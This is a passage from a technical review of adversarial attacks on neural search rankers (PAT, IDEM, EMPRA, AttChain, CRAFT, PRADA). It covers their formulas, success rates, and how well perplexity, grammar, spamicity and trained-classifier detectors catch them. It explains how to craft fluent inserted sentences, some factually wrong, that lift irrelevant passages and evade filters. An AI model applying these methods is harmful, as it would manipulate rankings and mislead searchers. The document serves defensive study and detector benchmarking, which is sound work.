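$$s(q,t) + \lambda_1 \log P(t) + \lambda_2\, f(p,t).$$

The first term is the surrogate's relevance score and the second is the language model's log-likelihood, as in the collision attack. The third is the consistency constraint, which uses next sentence prediction. In this task, part of BERT's original training, the model estimates whether one piece of text follows another in a real document. Half of the training pairs were combined at random, so texts on unrelated subjects tend to score low.

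Liu and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ to 0.8. Since $f$ is a probability, a trigger that does not fit the passage at all loses at most 0.8 compared with one that fits perfectly. A word a thousand times less likely than its rival loses 0.69 through the fluency term. A trigger that is completely out of place therefore loses about as much as one that contains a single very improbable word.

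Consistency with the passage should conflict with ranking more than fluency does, because fluent text can be about any topic. Passages at the bottom of a list are mostly about something other than the query, so words that match the query will rarely fit them.

As defined, $f$ measures whether the trigger could follow the passage, even though the attack puts the trigger in front. A shared topic helps in either order, but a phrase that works as a continuation may work poorly as an opening.

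### What each constraint costs

The main test used 100 queries from TREC DL 2019, a search benchmark built on the MS MARCO passages. For each query, Liu and colleagues again attacked the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 candidates. They also ran PAT with one or both constraints removed. The table gives the share of these 500 passages that triggers designed on the target's copy moved into the real target's top 20 and top 100.

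| Attack | BERT-Large, top 20 | BERT-Large, top 100 | MiniLM, top 20 | MiniLM, top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, no constraints | 25.2% | 40.0% | 17.2% | 33.4% |
| PAT, fluency only | 15.0% | 32.2% | 11.0% | 29.4% |
| PAT, consistency only | 15.6% | 31.2% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| PAT, both constraints | 7.2% | 21.6% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Query insertion | 74.0% | 91.2% | 68.4% | 89.8% |

Together, the two constraints eliminated about half of PAT's successes in the top 100 and more than 70% of those in the top 20. Song and colleagues' fluency constraint also hurt the attack most near the top of the list.

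On BERT-Large, the fluency and consistency constraints weaken the attack about equally, with a difference of five passages out of 500 in the top 100. On MiniLM, consistency weakens it much more than fluency does, and adding fluency to consistency makes almost no difference to the top 20. These results depend on the weights, and a larger $\lambda_1$ could make fluency weaken the attack more than consistency does.

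The higher figures in the paper's introduction, with nearly 98% of passages rising and nearly 40% reaching the top 100, match the runs without constraints. With both constraints, 92% to 94% of passages still rose, but most of them stayed far from the top.

The constraints reduced the attack's success less when Liu and colleagues moved the triggers to the end of the passage. There, the unconstrained version lifted 24.0% of passages into MiniLM's top 100 and the full version 17.2%, a difference of about 7 percentage points, compared with 18 at the front. The consistency term assumes that the trigger follows the passage, which is true when the trigger is at the end.

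Even the runs without constraints were under some pressure towards fluency, because a language model still proposed the words. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) compared PAT with the HotFlip-style search of Wang and colleagues, which doesn't use a language model to propose words. Both attacks could add up to 12 tokens and used surrogates trained on the same rankings. The HotFlip-style search put 61.5% of bottom-ranked passages into MiniLM's top ten, and PAT put 6.2% there. By this measure, an attacker who makes the text look natural loses about nine-tenths of the top-ten placements, which are the successes that matter most.

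Liu and colleagues had found HotFlip almost useless, with none of its triggers reaching MiniLM's top 100. Their version could use only six words, and it may have searched less thoroughly. Either difference could explain much of the disagreement.

### From 998th place to 65th

One query in the paper is "what type of eruption does pavolf have", presumably about Pavlof, a volcano in Alaska. The passage to be promoted, about the French and Indian War, ranked 998th. It probably became a candidate because it mentions the war's "eruption into a worldwide conflict".

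PAT moved the passage to 14th place without constraints and to 65th with both. Either is a large rise for a passage about an eighteenth-century war, but at ten results to a page, 14th place is on the second page and 65th is on the seventh, where few searchers look. The two versions with a single constraint reached 6th place, better than with no constraints, and 123rd, worse than with both. The search does not reliably find the best trigger, so the averages over 500 passages are a better guide than any single case.

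Text that satisfies both constraints may still make no sense. For a query about the age at which a baby can ride in a back carrier, Chen and colleagues used PAT on a passage about baby slings. The trigger, "about 30 year old babies can carry baby carriers back to age", moved the passage from 88th place to second. The trigger is on topic, and each word follows plausibly from the one or two before it, which is most of what the constraints require.

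### When the copy is poor

PAT's success depends heavily on the surrogate. Chen and colleagues attacked MiniLM with three surrogates of decreasing quality. The first was trained on MiniLM's rankings for 6,837 queries, and the second on its rankings for 200. The third was trained only on Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages. The table shows how many bottom-ranked passages reached the top 50.

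| Surrogate | Top ten shared with MiniLM | PAT | HotFlip-style search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,837 queries | 73% | 20.1% | 85.9% |
| 200 queries | 41% | 3.4% | 25.4% |
| Natural Questions only | 27% | 0.7% | 47.6% |

PAT's results are evidence against the idea that fluency helps an attack transfer to unfamiliar rankers. The earlier transfer tests had suggested that it might, because natural collisions held up better than unconstrained ones. With the worst surrogate, PAT kept about 3% of its success, while the HotFlip-style search kept more than half. The trigger PAT found with this surrogate for the passage about baby slings, "for example, may carry twenty cents", pushed the passage down from 88th place to 107th.

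PAT did even worse in a more recent test. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) ran its official code against MiniLM and got 0.5% of bottom-ranked passages into the top 50 on TREC DL 2019, where Liu and colleagues had reported 10.2%. The 0.5% is close to the result with the surrogate trained only on Natural Questions, so the reason may again be a surrogate that copies the target model poorly.

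They also tried PAT's triggers on RankZephyr, a reranker built on the large language model Mistral 7B. On MS MARCO queries, passages from the very bottom of the list gained fewer than four places on average. Documents that MiniLM had originally ranked between 51st and 100th lost about one place.

### Perplexity and grammar checkers

Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of triggers and genuine passages, then plotted the distributions. Triggers made without constraints had clearly higher perplexity than genuine passages. PAT's triggers also tended to have higher perplexity, but their distribution overlapped heavily with that of genuine passages. Liu and colleagues do not report how many triggers a filter would catch at a fixed false positive rate.

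The plot compares six-word triggers with whole passages, which is harder on the attacker than a filter that scores the doctored passage as a whole. Chen and colleagues measured whole passages, again with GPT-2:

| Mean perplexity | Passages ranked 51 to 100 | Bottom-ranked passages |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 37.3 | 50.5 |
| Query insertion | 45.4 | 67.5 |
| PAT | 50.9 | 71.4 |
| HotFlip-style search | 107.9 | 152.5 |

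PAT raised perplexity by about a fifth as much as the HotFlip-style search did, so its constraints work. But it raised perplexity more than pasting in the query did, because people write queries, and even a clumsy one is fairly predictable text. An attacker worried only about a perplexity filter would have little reason to choose PAT over pasting in the query, which is simpler and much stronger.

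PAT had a clearer advantage on grammar checkers in the original paper. The table shows how many issues Grammarly and another online checker, Chegg Writing, found in passages with triggers designed for MiniLM.

| Passage | Grammarly | Chegg Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 77 | 39 |
| PAT, both constraints | 98 | 59 |
| PAT, fluency only | 104 | 57 |
| PAT, consistency only | 112 | 67 |
| PAT, no constraints | 118 | 72 |
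| Query insertion | 132 | 71 |

The fluency constraint accounts for most of the improvement, which is expected because grammar checkers don't test whether a phrase suits the page. Natural collisions did slightly better than PAT on both checkers, but put only a quarter as many passages into MiniLM's top 100.

The gap between PAT and query insertion almost disappeared when Chen and colleagues repeated the Grammarly test on 100 documents per attack. Grammarly found an average of 2.40 errors in documents with PAT's triggers and 2.39 in those with pasted queries, against 1.80 in untouched ones. It made slightly fewer style suggestions for PAT, 6.2 per document compared with 6.5. Typed queries often lack capital letters and punctuation, so an attacker could probably remove some of the errors in a pasted query by adding them.

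### Spamicity, and whether stealth is worth the price

Among the automatic checks, PAT did best on spamicity. Liu and colleagues sampled 50 doctored passages per attack and scored each together with its query, using a TF-IDF-based detector that is stricter at lower thresholds. The detection rates in the table are theirs. The last two columns combine them with the success rates on MiniLM to estimate how many doctored passages would both escape the detector and reach the top 100, assuming the two outcomes are independent.

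| Threshold | Query insertion caught | PAT caught | Query insertion, uncaught and in top 100 | PAT, uncaught and in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 28% | 4% | 65% | 15% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 14% | 18% | 13% |
| 0.15 | 92% | 42% | 7% | 9% |
| 0.10 | 98% | 86% | 2% | 2% |

PAT is much harder to detect than query insertion, especially at a threshold of 0.20. But query insertion ranks so much better that more of its passages still both rank well and escape detection at that threshold, and PAT does better only at 0.15. When the same calculation is done for the top 20, query insertion does better at every threshold on both rankers. Each attack was tested on only 50 passages, so one passage changes a result by two percentage points and the figures for the strictest thresholds are rough.

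A search engine might not be able to use such strict settings. All four thresholds are well below the cut-off of about 0.65 that worked best for Zhou and colleagues on web pages, though scores for short passages may not be comparable. Liu and colleagues do not say how many untouched passages the detector would flag. A relevant passage tends to use the query's words, so a detector strict enough to catch nearly every pasted query could also remove good answers.

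The calculation assumes that a detected passage fails but brings no further penalty. PAT performs much worse than pasted queries on ranking alone, so the case for using it depends on the consequences of being caught. A site owner whose whole site could lose its ranking after one detection has more reason to choose a stealthier trigger, and people also noticed PAT's triggers far less often than pasted queries.

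Liu and colleagues expected query insertion to become less effective on real search engines, whose rankers learn from large query logs. But experiments with newer models give little sign that the vulnerability is disappearing. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that pasting a query, or only its words, into irrelevant passages led language models to label them as relevant. Most of the more capable models in the study resisted another kind of manipulation better than this one.

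## Whole sentences written by a language model (2023 to 2026)

PAT builds its trigger one word at a time, balancing ranking against fluency and fit at every step. In Chen and colleagues' method, IDEM (Imperceptible Document Manipulation), a language model instead writes hundreds of complete sentences with no ranking objective, and a ranker then picks one. The chosen sentence raises a passage's rank about as much as pasting in the query does, and it leaves the passage's perplexity almost unchanged.

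### Filling a blank between the query and the passage

IDEM uses BART, a model that Facebook trained to restore missing stretches of text. The attacker gives BART the query, the words "It is known that", a blank and then the passage. BART fills the blank with text that fits what comes before and after it, so the new sentence tends to be about the query and to lead into the passage. The opening words do not appear in the final text, but they steer BART towards statements of fact. Replacing them with the awkward "It is about that" lowered the share of passages reaching the top ten from 78% to 61%.

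BART samples each word from the 50 likeliest, which gives a different sentence on each run. Chen and colleagues keep up to 100 or 500 sentences of at most 12 words and try each one at every sentence boundary in the passage. A passage of four sentences has five such positions, so 500 sentences give 2,500 doctored versions. Each version $d'$ gets a merging score for the query $q$:

$$\mathrm{score}(q,d') = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{coh}(d') + (1-\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{rel}(q,d').$$

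Here $\mathrm{rel}$ is the surrogate ranker's relevance score, and $\mathrm{coh}$ is a coherence score from BERT's next sentence prediction, which PAT also used. For a sentence in the middle of the passage, $\mathrm{coh}$ averages the predictions for the joins before and after it. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and the attack selects the version with the highest total. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 for passages ranked between 51st and 100th and 0.1 for the five lowest-ranked of 1,000 candidates. The formula has no fluency term because the attack relies on BART for fluency.

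### Fluent sentences against gibberish

The table compares IDEM with query insertion, PAT and Brittle-BERT, which is later papers' name for Wang and colleagues' HotFlip-style search. All the attacks targeted the MiniLM reranker, and those that need a surrogate model used the best one. The passages corresponded to 1,000 MS MARCO queries, and perplexity was calculated over each whole passage with GPT-2.

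| Attack | Ranked 51 to 100: reached top ten | Mean perplexity | Bottom-ranked: reached top ten | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 37.3 | – | 50.5 |
| Query insertion | 86.9% | 45.4 | 47.8% | 67.5 |
| PAT | 30.6% | 50.9 | 6.2% | 71.4 |
| Brittle-BERT | 81.3% | 107.9 | 61.5% | 152.5 |
| IDEM, 100 sentences | 77.9% | 36.2 | 41.4% | 54.6 |
| IDEM, 500 sentences | 87.4% | 36.4 | 54.3% | 54.9 |

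On the passages ranked 51 to 100, IDEM with 500 sentences beat Brittle-BERT's unconstrained search and slightly lowered the average perplexity, so the average shows no increase for a perplexity filter to detect. Brittle-BERT did better on the bottom-ranked passages, by about seven percentage points, so the fluency constraint still made the attack less effective where the passage was least related to the query. But Brittle-BERT tripled the perplexity of those passages, while IDEM raised it by only 4.4 points, about a quarter as much as pasting in the query did.

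Brittle-BERT's gibberish also took far longer to generate than IDEM's sentences. On one graphics card, Brittle-BERT needed nearly 800 hours for 5,000 passages, or almost ten minutes each, while IDEM with 100 sentences needed 11.3 hours, or about eight seconds each.

IDEM did less well when Grammarly checked the passages. Those with IDEM's sentences averaged 2.31 errors, almost as many as those with pasted queries (2.39). Untouched passages averaged 1.80, and those with Brittle-BERT's triggers averaged 3.74. IDEM was further ahead of pasted queries on Grammarly's overall quality score, with 57 against 49. Untouched passages scored 59, and those with Brittle-BERT's triggers scored 41.

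IDEM also depended less on how well the surrogate matched the target model. With the surrogate trained only on Natural Questions, IDEM put 65.3% of the passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten, while Brittle-BERT fell to 43.4% and PAT to 2.7%. A poor surrogate can pick the wrong sentence from IDEM's list, but every sentence on the list is already about the query, whereas Brittle-BERT and PAT use the surrogate to choose the individual words.

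### Why the trade-off almost disappears

IDEM can write fluent sentences that rank well largely because it is allowed to talk about the query. Song and colleagues had banned the query's words and similar ones, so their search had to find fluent text that was about something else but still scored as a match, and few sentences meet both conditions. IDEM puts the query in front of the blank, and a sentence that continues naturally from a query about baby carriers will probably mention babies and carriers. Those words raise both the sentence's probability under the language model and its ranking. IDEM's 87.4% is close to the 86.9% that the bare query achieves, which suggests that its sentences mostly work as fluent restatements of the query.

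Permission to use query words cannot be the whole explanation, because PAT had it too, and also favoured words from the top results. PAT scores unfinished phrases, so it can discard the start of a sentence that would have ranked well once complete, and it may keep a run of likely words that never becomes a sentence. IDEM compares only finished sentences. Generating 500 sentences instead of 100 raised its top-ten share by nearly ten percentage points and changed the mean perplexity by only 0.2, so an attacker can gain rank by generating more sentences without accepting less fluent ones.

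Weighting coherence more heavily eventually reduces IDEM's success, and as with PAT, the effect depends on the passage. The rate of reaching the top ten began to fall at $\alpha = 0.5$ for passages ranked 51 to 100, but already at 0.1 for the bottom-ranked ones. When IDEM chose sentences by coherence alone, ignoring their effect on ranking, mean perplexity dropped to 31.8 and 43.6 for the two groups, well below that of the untouched passages.

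These experiments do not isolate the effect of query words. Doing so would require running IDEM with the query's words banned, as in the collision attack, and Chen and colleagues did not report such a run. The large gap between the two lines of work is also due to different rankers, text lengths and starting positions.

### A trigger, or text that only looks relevant?

A semantic collision is a ranking error, since an unrelated text should not score as a match. IDEM's sentences are harder to classify, because adding a sentence about the query makes a passage slightly more relevant to it, and a good ranker should raise the passage's score accordingly. If the sentence also answered the query correctly, adding it would be ordinary editing.

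But IDEM does not check whether the sentence is true or useful. For the query about the age at which a baby can ride in a back carrier, it moved the passage about slings from 88th place to first by adding "Most parents wear infant carriers around age 3, 4, and 5", which looks like an answer but is wrong. Another version reached ninth place with "A child of any age can wear shoes with a sling", which is grammatical nonsense containing the words "age", "wear" and "sling".

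In *EMPRA*, Bigdeli and colleagues ran IDEM on a passage about prenatal vitamins for the query "Can anyone take prenatal vitamins?" IDEM inserted the sentence "Children, not pregnant mothers, cannot take prenatal vitamins." The passage rose from 91st place to second, and its perplexity fell from 19.2 to 18.4.

It is still reasonable to call such a sentence a trigger, because the rest of the page is as unhelpful as before and one sentence of at most 12 words was enough to move over half of the bottom-ranked passages into the top ten. But the attack now exploits a different weakness. Gibberish works because a ranker responds to odd combinations of tokens that no reader would take for an answer, whereas IDEM's sentences exploit the fact that the ranker measures relevance to the query but not correctness. Better modelling of language should help with the first problem, but would not by itself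 solve the second. A search engine also cannot simply ignore a lone relevant sentence, since many genuine passages contain the answer in a single sentence.

### EMPRA: moving a sentence towards the query

EMPRA starts from the passage's own sentences. An embedding model turns each sentence into a vector, and the attack moves that vector towards an anchor, which is the query, the top-ranked document or the sentence in that document closest to the one under attack. Each step changes the sentence vector $E$ by

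$$E^{(t+1)} = E^{(t)} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\nabla \cos(E^{(t)}, A),\, -\epsilon,\, \epsilon\big),$$

where $A$ is the anchor's vector, $\cos$ measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and the gradient shows how to bring them closer. The clip limits each step so that the result keeps some of the original sentence's meaning. After 25 steps, a second model turns the vector back into words. It proposes a text, compares the text's vector with the target and revises until the two are close. EMPRA then chooses a text and a position with the same kind of merging score as IDEM.

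With the best surrogate, EMPRA put 95.6% of passages ranked 51 to 100 into MiniLM's top ten, at a mean perplexity of 34.4. On bottom-ranked passages, which are the hardest to promote, it reached 64.9% at a perplexity of 47.1, while Brittle-BERT's unconstrained search reached 61.5% at 152.5. In a longer version of the paper from February 2026, Bigdeli and colleagues report comparable gains on the TREC DL 2019 and 2020 benchmarks.

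The comparison favours EMPRA in the length of the added text. Brittle-BERT and IDEM could add 12 tokens or words, while a later test by the same group measured an average of about 30 added tokens for EMPRA. A longer insertion gives the ranker more to match. It also moves the passage's average perplexity closer to that of the added text, so a long, predictable insertion can lower the perplexity of a passage that was hard to predict.

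EMPRA does not need a copy of the target ranker. Bigdeli and colleagues tried choosing the final triggers with four rankers trained on public data from other sources, and 74% to 85% of passages ranked 51 to 100 reached the top ten. The ranker that performed best at ordinary search was the least useful for choosing triggers.

Their study also tested a classifier of linguistic acceptability (whether a text is grammatical), a RoBERTa model trained on sentences that linguists had labelled as acceptable or not. The next table shows how often it flagged passages as unacceptable, along with Grammarly's quality score for the same sample of 32 passages per attack. In the GPT-4 row, the model received only a short instruction to rewrite the passage so that it would rank high for the query.

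| Passage | Grammarly quality score | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 83 | 22% |
| GPT-4 rewrite | 87 | 16% |
| IDEM | 80 | 28% |
| EMPRA | 79 | 28% |
| PAT | 77 | 53% |
| Query insertion | 75 | 53% |
| Brittle-BERT | 71 | 94% |

The classifier detects gibberish well but is close to useless against whole sentences. It flagged nine of the 32 passages from EMPRA and seven of the 32 untouched ones. GPT-4's rewrites looked cleaner than the originals on both tests, so a filter built on either would have scored the doctored text better. The rewrites ranked less well, with 65.0% of passages from ranks 51 to 100 and 28.7% of bottom-ranked ones reaching the top ten. GPT-4 also changed the whole passage, which an attacker with a particular message to spread may not want.

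### Prompting a chatbot in rounds

A single instruction doesn't tell GPT-4 how the ranker responds. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) provides that information over five rounds. Its method, AttChain, first draws 20 documents that rank above the target document, heavily favoring those near the top. A language model picks the five most useful as anchors. For each anchor, the model edits the target document by borrowing key phrases from the anchor. The attack keeps the edit that raises the target most in the ranking and starts the next round from that version.

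The number of words it may change depends on how far the document has to climb. For a target document that started at rank $r_0$ and now stands at $r$, and an anchor at rank $r_a$, the allowance is

$$\frac{r - r_a}{r_0} \times 25.$$

AttChain may therefore change about 18 words in a document ranked 98th when the anchor is ranked 28th. In later rounds, the gap between document and anchor is smaller, so the edits are finer. AttChain sends the real ranker an average of 25 queries per document and trains no surrogate. It rewrites phrases throughout the document, so its result is not strictly a trigger, though the aim is the same.

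The tests used full web documents from MS MARCO, with only 100 candidates per query. Against a BERT reranker, AttChain with GPT-3.5 moved 94.9% of documents ranked 30 to 60 into the top ten, and 39.1% of the five lowest-ranked. IDEM's figures were 85.6% and 25.8%. Even crude term spamming, which overwrites words with query terms, lifted 84.3% of the documents ranked 30 to 60. The documents in these tests started much closer to the top than those in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

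The edited documents had a mean perplexity of 38.3 under GPT-2, compared with 43.8 for the originals and 48.5 for IDEM's documents. Liu and colleagues plotted the perplexities of edited and original documents and found too much overlap for a filter to separate them.

### CRAFT: training a model to write triggers

The 2026 attack CRAFT trains a language model to write the sentences it inserts. Bigdeli and colleagues first gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, the top five results for a query and used it to generate candidate sentences. They inserted each sentence at different points in a low-ranked passage and used MiniLM to compute the new rank. If no sentence reached the top ten, they gave Qwen3-32B its best attempts and had it try again, up to five times.

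A sentence could not contain the query or directly answer it, but had to include at least five query-related terms or close equivalents. Bigdeli and colleagues call the five-term rule a coherence constraint, though a count of query-related terms measures relevance more than fit. Sentences written under these rules seem about to answer a question. For the query "learn how to fill out income tax return", the trained model wrote a sentence saying that the job involves "carefully reviewing each section for accuracy". The sentence does not contain the query word for word and gives almost no help, yet it moved the passage from 72nd place to fourth.

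The most successful sentences became training data for two other open models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters. A second stage, direct preference optimisation, used pairs of the model's own sentences to train it to favour those that had reached the top ten over those that had just missed. With the stronger model, built on Llama, this stage raised the top-ten share on TREC DL 2019 from 66.0% to 79.5% for passages ranked 51 to 100, and from 39.7% to 56.9% for the bottom-ranked ones. The attacker no longer needs a ranker to write the sentences, but the published procedure still needs some ranker to choose the best of the finished candidates.

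The next table compares the attacks on TREC DL 2019 by the share of passages that reached the top ten, with both MiniLM and RankZephyr as targets.

| Attack | MiniLM, ranked 51 to 100 | MiniLM, bottom-ranked | RankZephyr, ranked 51 to 100 | RankZephyr, bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle-BERT | 42.1% | 16.1% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| IDEM | 63.9% | 26.2% | 23.2% | 8.4% |
| AttChain | 64.8% | 35.0% | 30.9% | 12.6% |
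| EMPRA | 78.7% | 44.2% | 32.1% | 15.5% |
| CRAFT, Llama version | 79.5% | 56.9% | 41.1% | 23.5% |

The paper's MS MARCO results are much lower for every attack, with IDEM at 32.1% and CRAFT at 44.5% for passages ranked 51 to 100. This is at least partly because the test set was unusually hard. CRAFT's own data generation had failed to produce a large enough gain for 125 of the 200 test queries. These results therefore cannot show that IDEM's original 87.4% was wrong.

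RankZephyr, the reranker built on a large language model, resists all the attacks better than MiniLM does, and it resists gibberish best. Among passages ranked 51 to 100, Brittle-BERT kept less than a tenth of its top-ten successes, while the attacks that write sentences kept between a third and a half, so writing fluently does not put an attacker at a disadvantage against this kind of ranker. These results suggest that sensible, on-topic sentences transfer to unfamiliar rankers, even if merely likely strings of words do not. PAT's poor transfer had been evidence against the idea that fluency helps with such rankers.

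CRAFT is limited more by subject matter than by grammar. Bigdeli and colleagues had a language model sort 100 failures from each group of passages by likely cause. Among the bottom-ranked passages, it attributed 67 failures to a topic mismatch. In one case, the query was about the length of a day on Venus and the passage was about how many days disability hearings take, so adding a fluent sentence about Venus was not enough. Among passages ranked 51 to 100, the most common cause, with 40 cases, was an added sentence that repeated what the passage already said.

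Perplexity shows the same mismatch. The sentences that Qwen3 wrote for the training data raised the mean perplexity of bottom-ranked passages from 51.4 to 67.4, about as much as pasted queries had in earlier tests, although the acceptability classifier scored the altered passages the same as the originals. On the MS MARCO test queries, passages with sentences from the finished attack, CRAFT, had a mean perplexity of 42.5, compared with 45.1 for untouched passages, and both had an acceptability score of 0.8. IDEM's passages scored 0.7, those of EMPRA and AttChain 0.6, and Brittle-BERT's 0.2.

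### The trace left in the vocabulary

If a sentence ranks because it mentions the query, term-based detectors can look for that mention, which perplexity filters cannot do. Searching for the exact query would catch query insertion but not IDEM. Spamicity does not need an exact match.

Liu and colleagues ran a spamicity detector on documents from five attacks. At the loosest threshold, it caught 16.8% of IDEM's documents, 9.1% of PAT's, 6.3% of AttChain's and 39.2% of term-spammed documents. At the strictest, it caught 71.8% of IDEM's and 38.2% of AttChain's. The detector therefore missed PAT's unreadable triggers more often than IDEM's readable ones. Liu and colleagues did not report a rate for untouched documents, so it is unclear how many genuine pages a filter would remove at these thresholds.

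An example from the same paper shows how AttChain can avoid the problem. For the query "treating tension headaches medication", IDEM added a sentence containing "tension", "headaches" and "medications". AttChain used "strain or pressure" and "drug-based strategies" instead, and the document rose to second place, compared with seventh for IDEM. Neural rankers respond to meaning, so a synonym can have much of the same effect as a query word without increasing that word's count.

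Bigdeli and colleagues found the reverse order when they ran a spamicity detector on 100 passages per attack. It flagged AttChain and EMPRA more often than IDEM, and CRAFT about as often as untouched text. Differences between the studies could explain the reversal. AttChain's edits add about 20 tokens, a small share of a full web page but a large share of a short passage, where IDEM adds only about 12. The thresholds also don't correspond, since Liu and colleagues' detector flags more documents as the threshold falls, while Bigdeli and colleagues warn that raising theirs would flag too many genuine ones. CRAFT's low count fits how spamicity works, since five different query-related terms that appear once each add little repetition.

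## Testing the detectors on one benchmark (2023)

The detection rates so far come from separate papers, each with its own passages and thresholds, and mostly from the people who built the attacks. In 2023, Chen and colleagues, who had built IDEM, published a benchmark that anyone can use to compare detectors. It contains passages doctored with IDEM, PAT and an attack called PRADA, with about 144,000 for training detectors, 10,000 for tuning them and 10,000 for testing them.

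The MiniLM reranker ordered the BM25 candidates for each of about 57,000 MS MARCO queries. For each query and attack, one passage ranked 51st or lower was chosen at random, and the doctored version was kept if it ranked higher than the original. By this loose standard, IDEM succeeded for nearly every training query, PAT for 95% and PRADA for 93%.

The benchmark pairs every doctored passage with its untouched original, so a detector that classifies one passage at a time is given equal numbers of both, and guessing would be 50% accurate. In a second task, which is closer to real search, the detector filters doctored passages out of whole lists of candidates.

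### PRADA swaps words instead of adding them

PRADA adds nothing to a passage. Like AttChain, it rewrites the text that is already there, in this case by replacing words with near-synonyms. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, designed it for an attacker who can see only the order of the results. They train a surrogate on the target's rankings, treating the top results for each query as relevant. To promote a document $d$ with a change $p$, the attack tries to reduce

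$$\sum_{d'} \max\big(0,\; \beta - f_s(q, d+p) + f_s(q, d')\big),$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate's relevance score, $d'$ runs over the other documents in the list and $\beta$ is a margin, often set to 1. Each term falls to zero once the doctored document outscores the other one by at least the margin.

The surrogate's gradient shows which words affect the document's score most. PRADA shifts the vectors of those words in the direction that reduces the sum. A shifted vector rarely belongs to a real word, so the attack picks the synonym whose vector lies closest to it. It goes through the important words one by one and keeps a swap only if the document's rank improves. The synonyms can be loose. In the paper's illustration, the candidates to replace "diabetes" are "insulin", "glucose" and "sugar".

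PRADA is a weak and conspicuous attack. When Bigdeli and colleagues compared it with EMPRA, PRADA moved 3.5% of passages ranked 51 to 100 into the top ten, while IDEM moved 87.4%. PRADA moved almost none of the bottom-ranked passages into the top ten. It also raised mean perplexity from 37 to 94. In a later test by Bigdeli and colleagues, PRADA changed about 15 tokens per passage. These changes occur wherever the important words are, and each can also make the words after it harder to predict. PRADA is therefore easier to detect than IDEM, but detecting it is less useful. Averaging results over the three attacks makes a detector look more useful than it would be against a capable attacker.

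### One passage at a time

Three of the detectors, the spamicity score, GPT-2 perplexity and a classifier of linguistic acceptability, need no examples of attacks. The acceptability classifier is the same RoBERTa model that the EMPRA study used later. Chen and colleagues gave each of these three the threshold that worked best on the training passages. They also trained BERT and RoBERTa to tell doctored passages from untouched ones. The table gives each detector's accuracy after training or tuning on all three attacks. The trained classifiers in the table take only the passage as input, not the query.

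| Detector | PRADA | PAT | IDEM | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 48.9% | 58.3% | 69.8% | 59.2% |
| Perplexity | 74.5% | 59.7% | 50.8% | 61.4% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 80.9% | 80.3% | 58.7% | 73.1% |
| BERT, trained | 93.1% | 97.6% | 94.2% | 95.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 98.0% |

Spamicity and perplexity have similar averages but fail on different attacks. The perplexity filter flagged 27.6% of IDEM's passages and 26.1% of the originals, so it was almost useless for detecting IDEM. Spamicity did best on IDEM, probably because IDEM's sentences repeat words from the query. On PRADA it did slightly worse than guessing, flagging 25.8% of the altered passages and 28.1% of the originals. Swapping a keyword for a synonym can make a passage less repetitive, and so less likely to be flagged for keyword stuffing. In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues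 (2026) found a similar division on product descriptions, where a keyword filter and a language-model judge caught different manipulations.

Combining the two detectors would help only a little. If their errors are independent, a filter that discards any passage either one flags would catch about 78% of IDEM's passages, 70% of PAT's and 83% of PRADA's, but would also discard nearly half of the unaltered passages. Its overall accuracy would be about 65%, compared with 61% for perplexity alone.

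Changing the threshold does not make perplexity useful against IDEM either. When Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using IDEM's passages alone, it fell from 44 to 24.3. The filter then caught 62% of IDEM's passages but also discarded 58% of the originals, for an accuracy of 52%.

Linguistic acceptability did best of the three untrained checks, almost entirely because of its results on PAT and PRADA. It caught about 86% of the passages from each of those attacks but only 45% of IDEM's, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the originals. IDEM adds complete sentences, which a classifier trained on linguists' judgements of grammar is less likely to flag.

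### Attacks the classifier has not seen

The trained classifiers are accurate because their training data included all three attacks. Chen and colleagues also trained them on one attack at a time and tested them on the others. The next table shows the share of doctored passages that RoBERTa detected without access to the query.

| Trained on | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught |
|---|---|---|---|
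| PRADA | 99.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| PAT | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| IDEM | 2.2% | 11.7% | 96.1% |

After training on PRADA, RoBERTa detected none of the 3,472 passages from IDEM. Its accuracy on unfamiliar attacks was close to chance, between 49.7% and 55.6%, because it passed nearly every text, including at least 97% of the originals. A search engine using such a classifier would wrongly flag few honest sites but would get no warning that a new attack was getting through.

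BERT scored slightly lower than RoBERTa on familiar attacks and usually did a little better on new ones. After training on IDEM, BERT caught 26.6% of PAT's passages, or 46.1% when it also received the query as input. Chen and colleagues suggest that this transfer worked better than the others because PAT and IDEM are similar methods. Both insert text that matches the query, and a classifier that receives the query may be able to detect the match.

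The acceptability classifier, which was not trained on any attacks, was more dependable. With its threshold set on PRADA alone, it detected 82% of PAT's passages and 39% of IDEM's. Its accuracy over all three attacks stayed between 71% and 73% whichever attack Chen and colleagues used to set the threshold. The trained classifiers without the query scored 66% to 70% in the same test, even though each had been trained on one of the three attacks. But with the PRADA threshold, the acceptability classifier wrongly flagged 22% of the originals, so it could not simply replace them.

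Accuracies above 99% suggest that some attacks leave a consistent pattern that a classifier can learn without learning much about manipulation in general. PAT, for example, always puts its trigger at the start of the passage. Chen and colleagues did not establish which features their classifiers relied on.

### Cleaning up whole result lists

In the second task, the detector screens up to 1,000 BM25 candidates for each query and removes the passages it classifies as doctored. MiniLM then reranks the rest. Each list contains at most three doctored passages, one from each attack. The measure of ranking quality is again mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results (MRR@10), which is higher when the first relevant passage is closer to the top.

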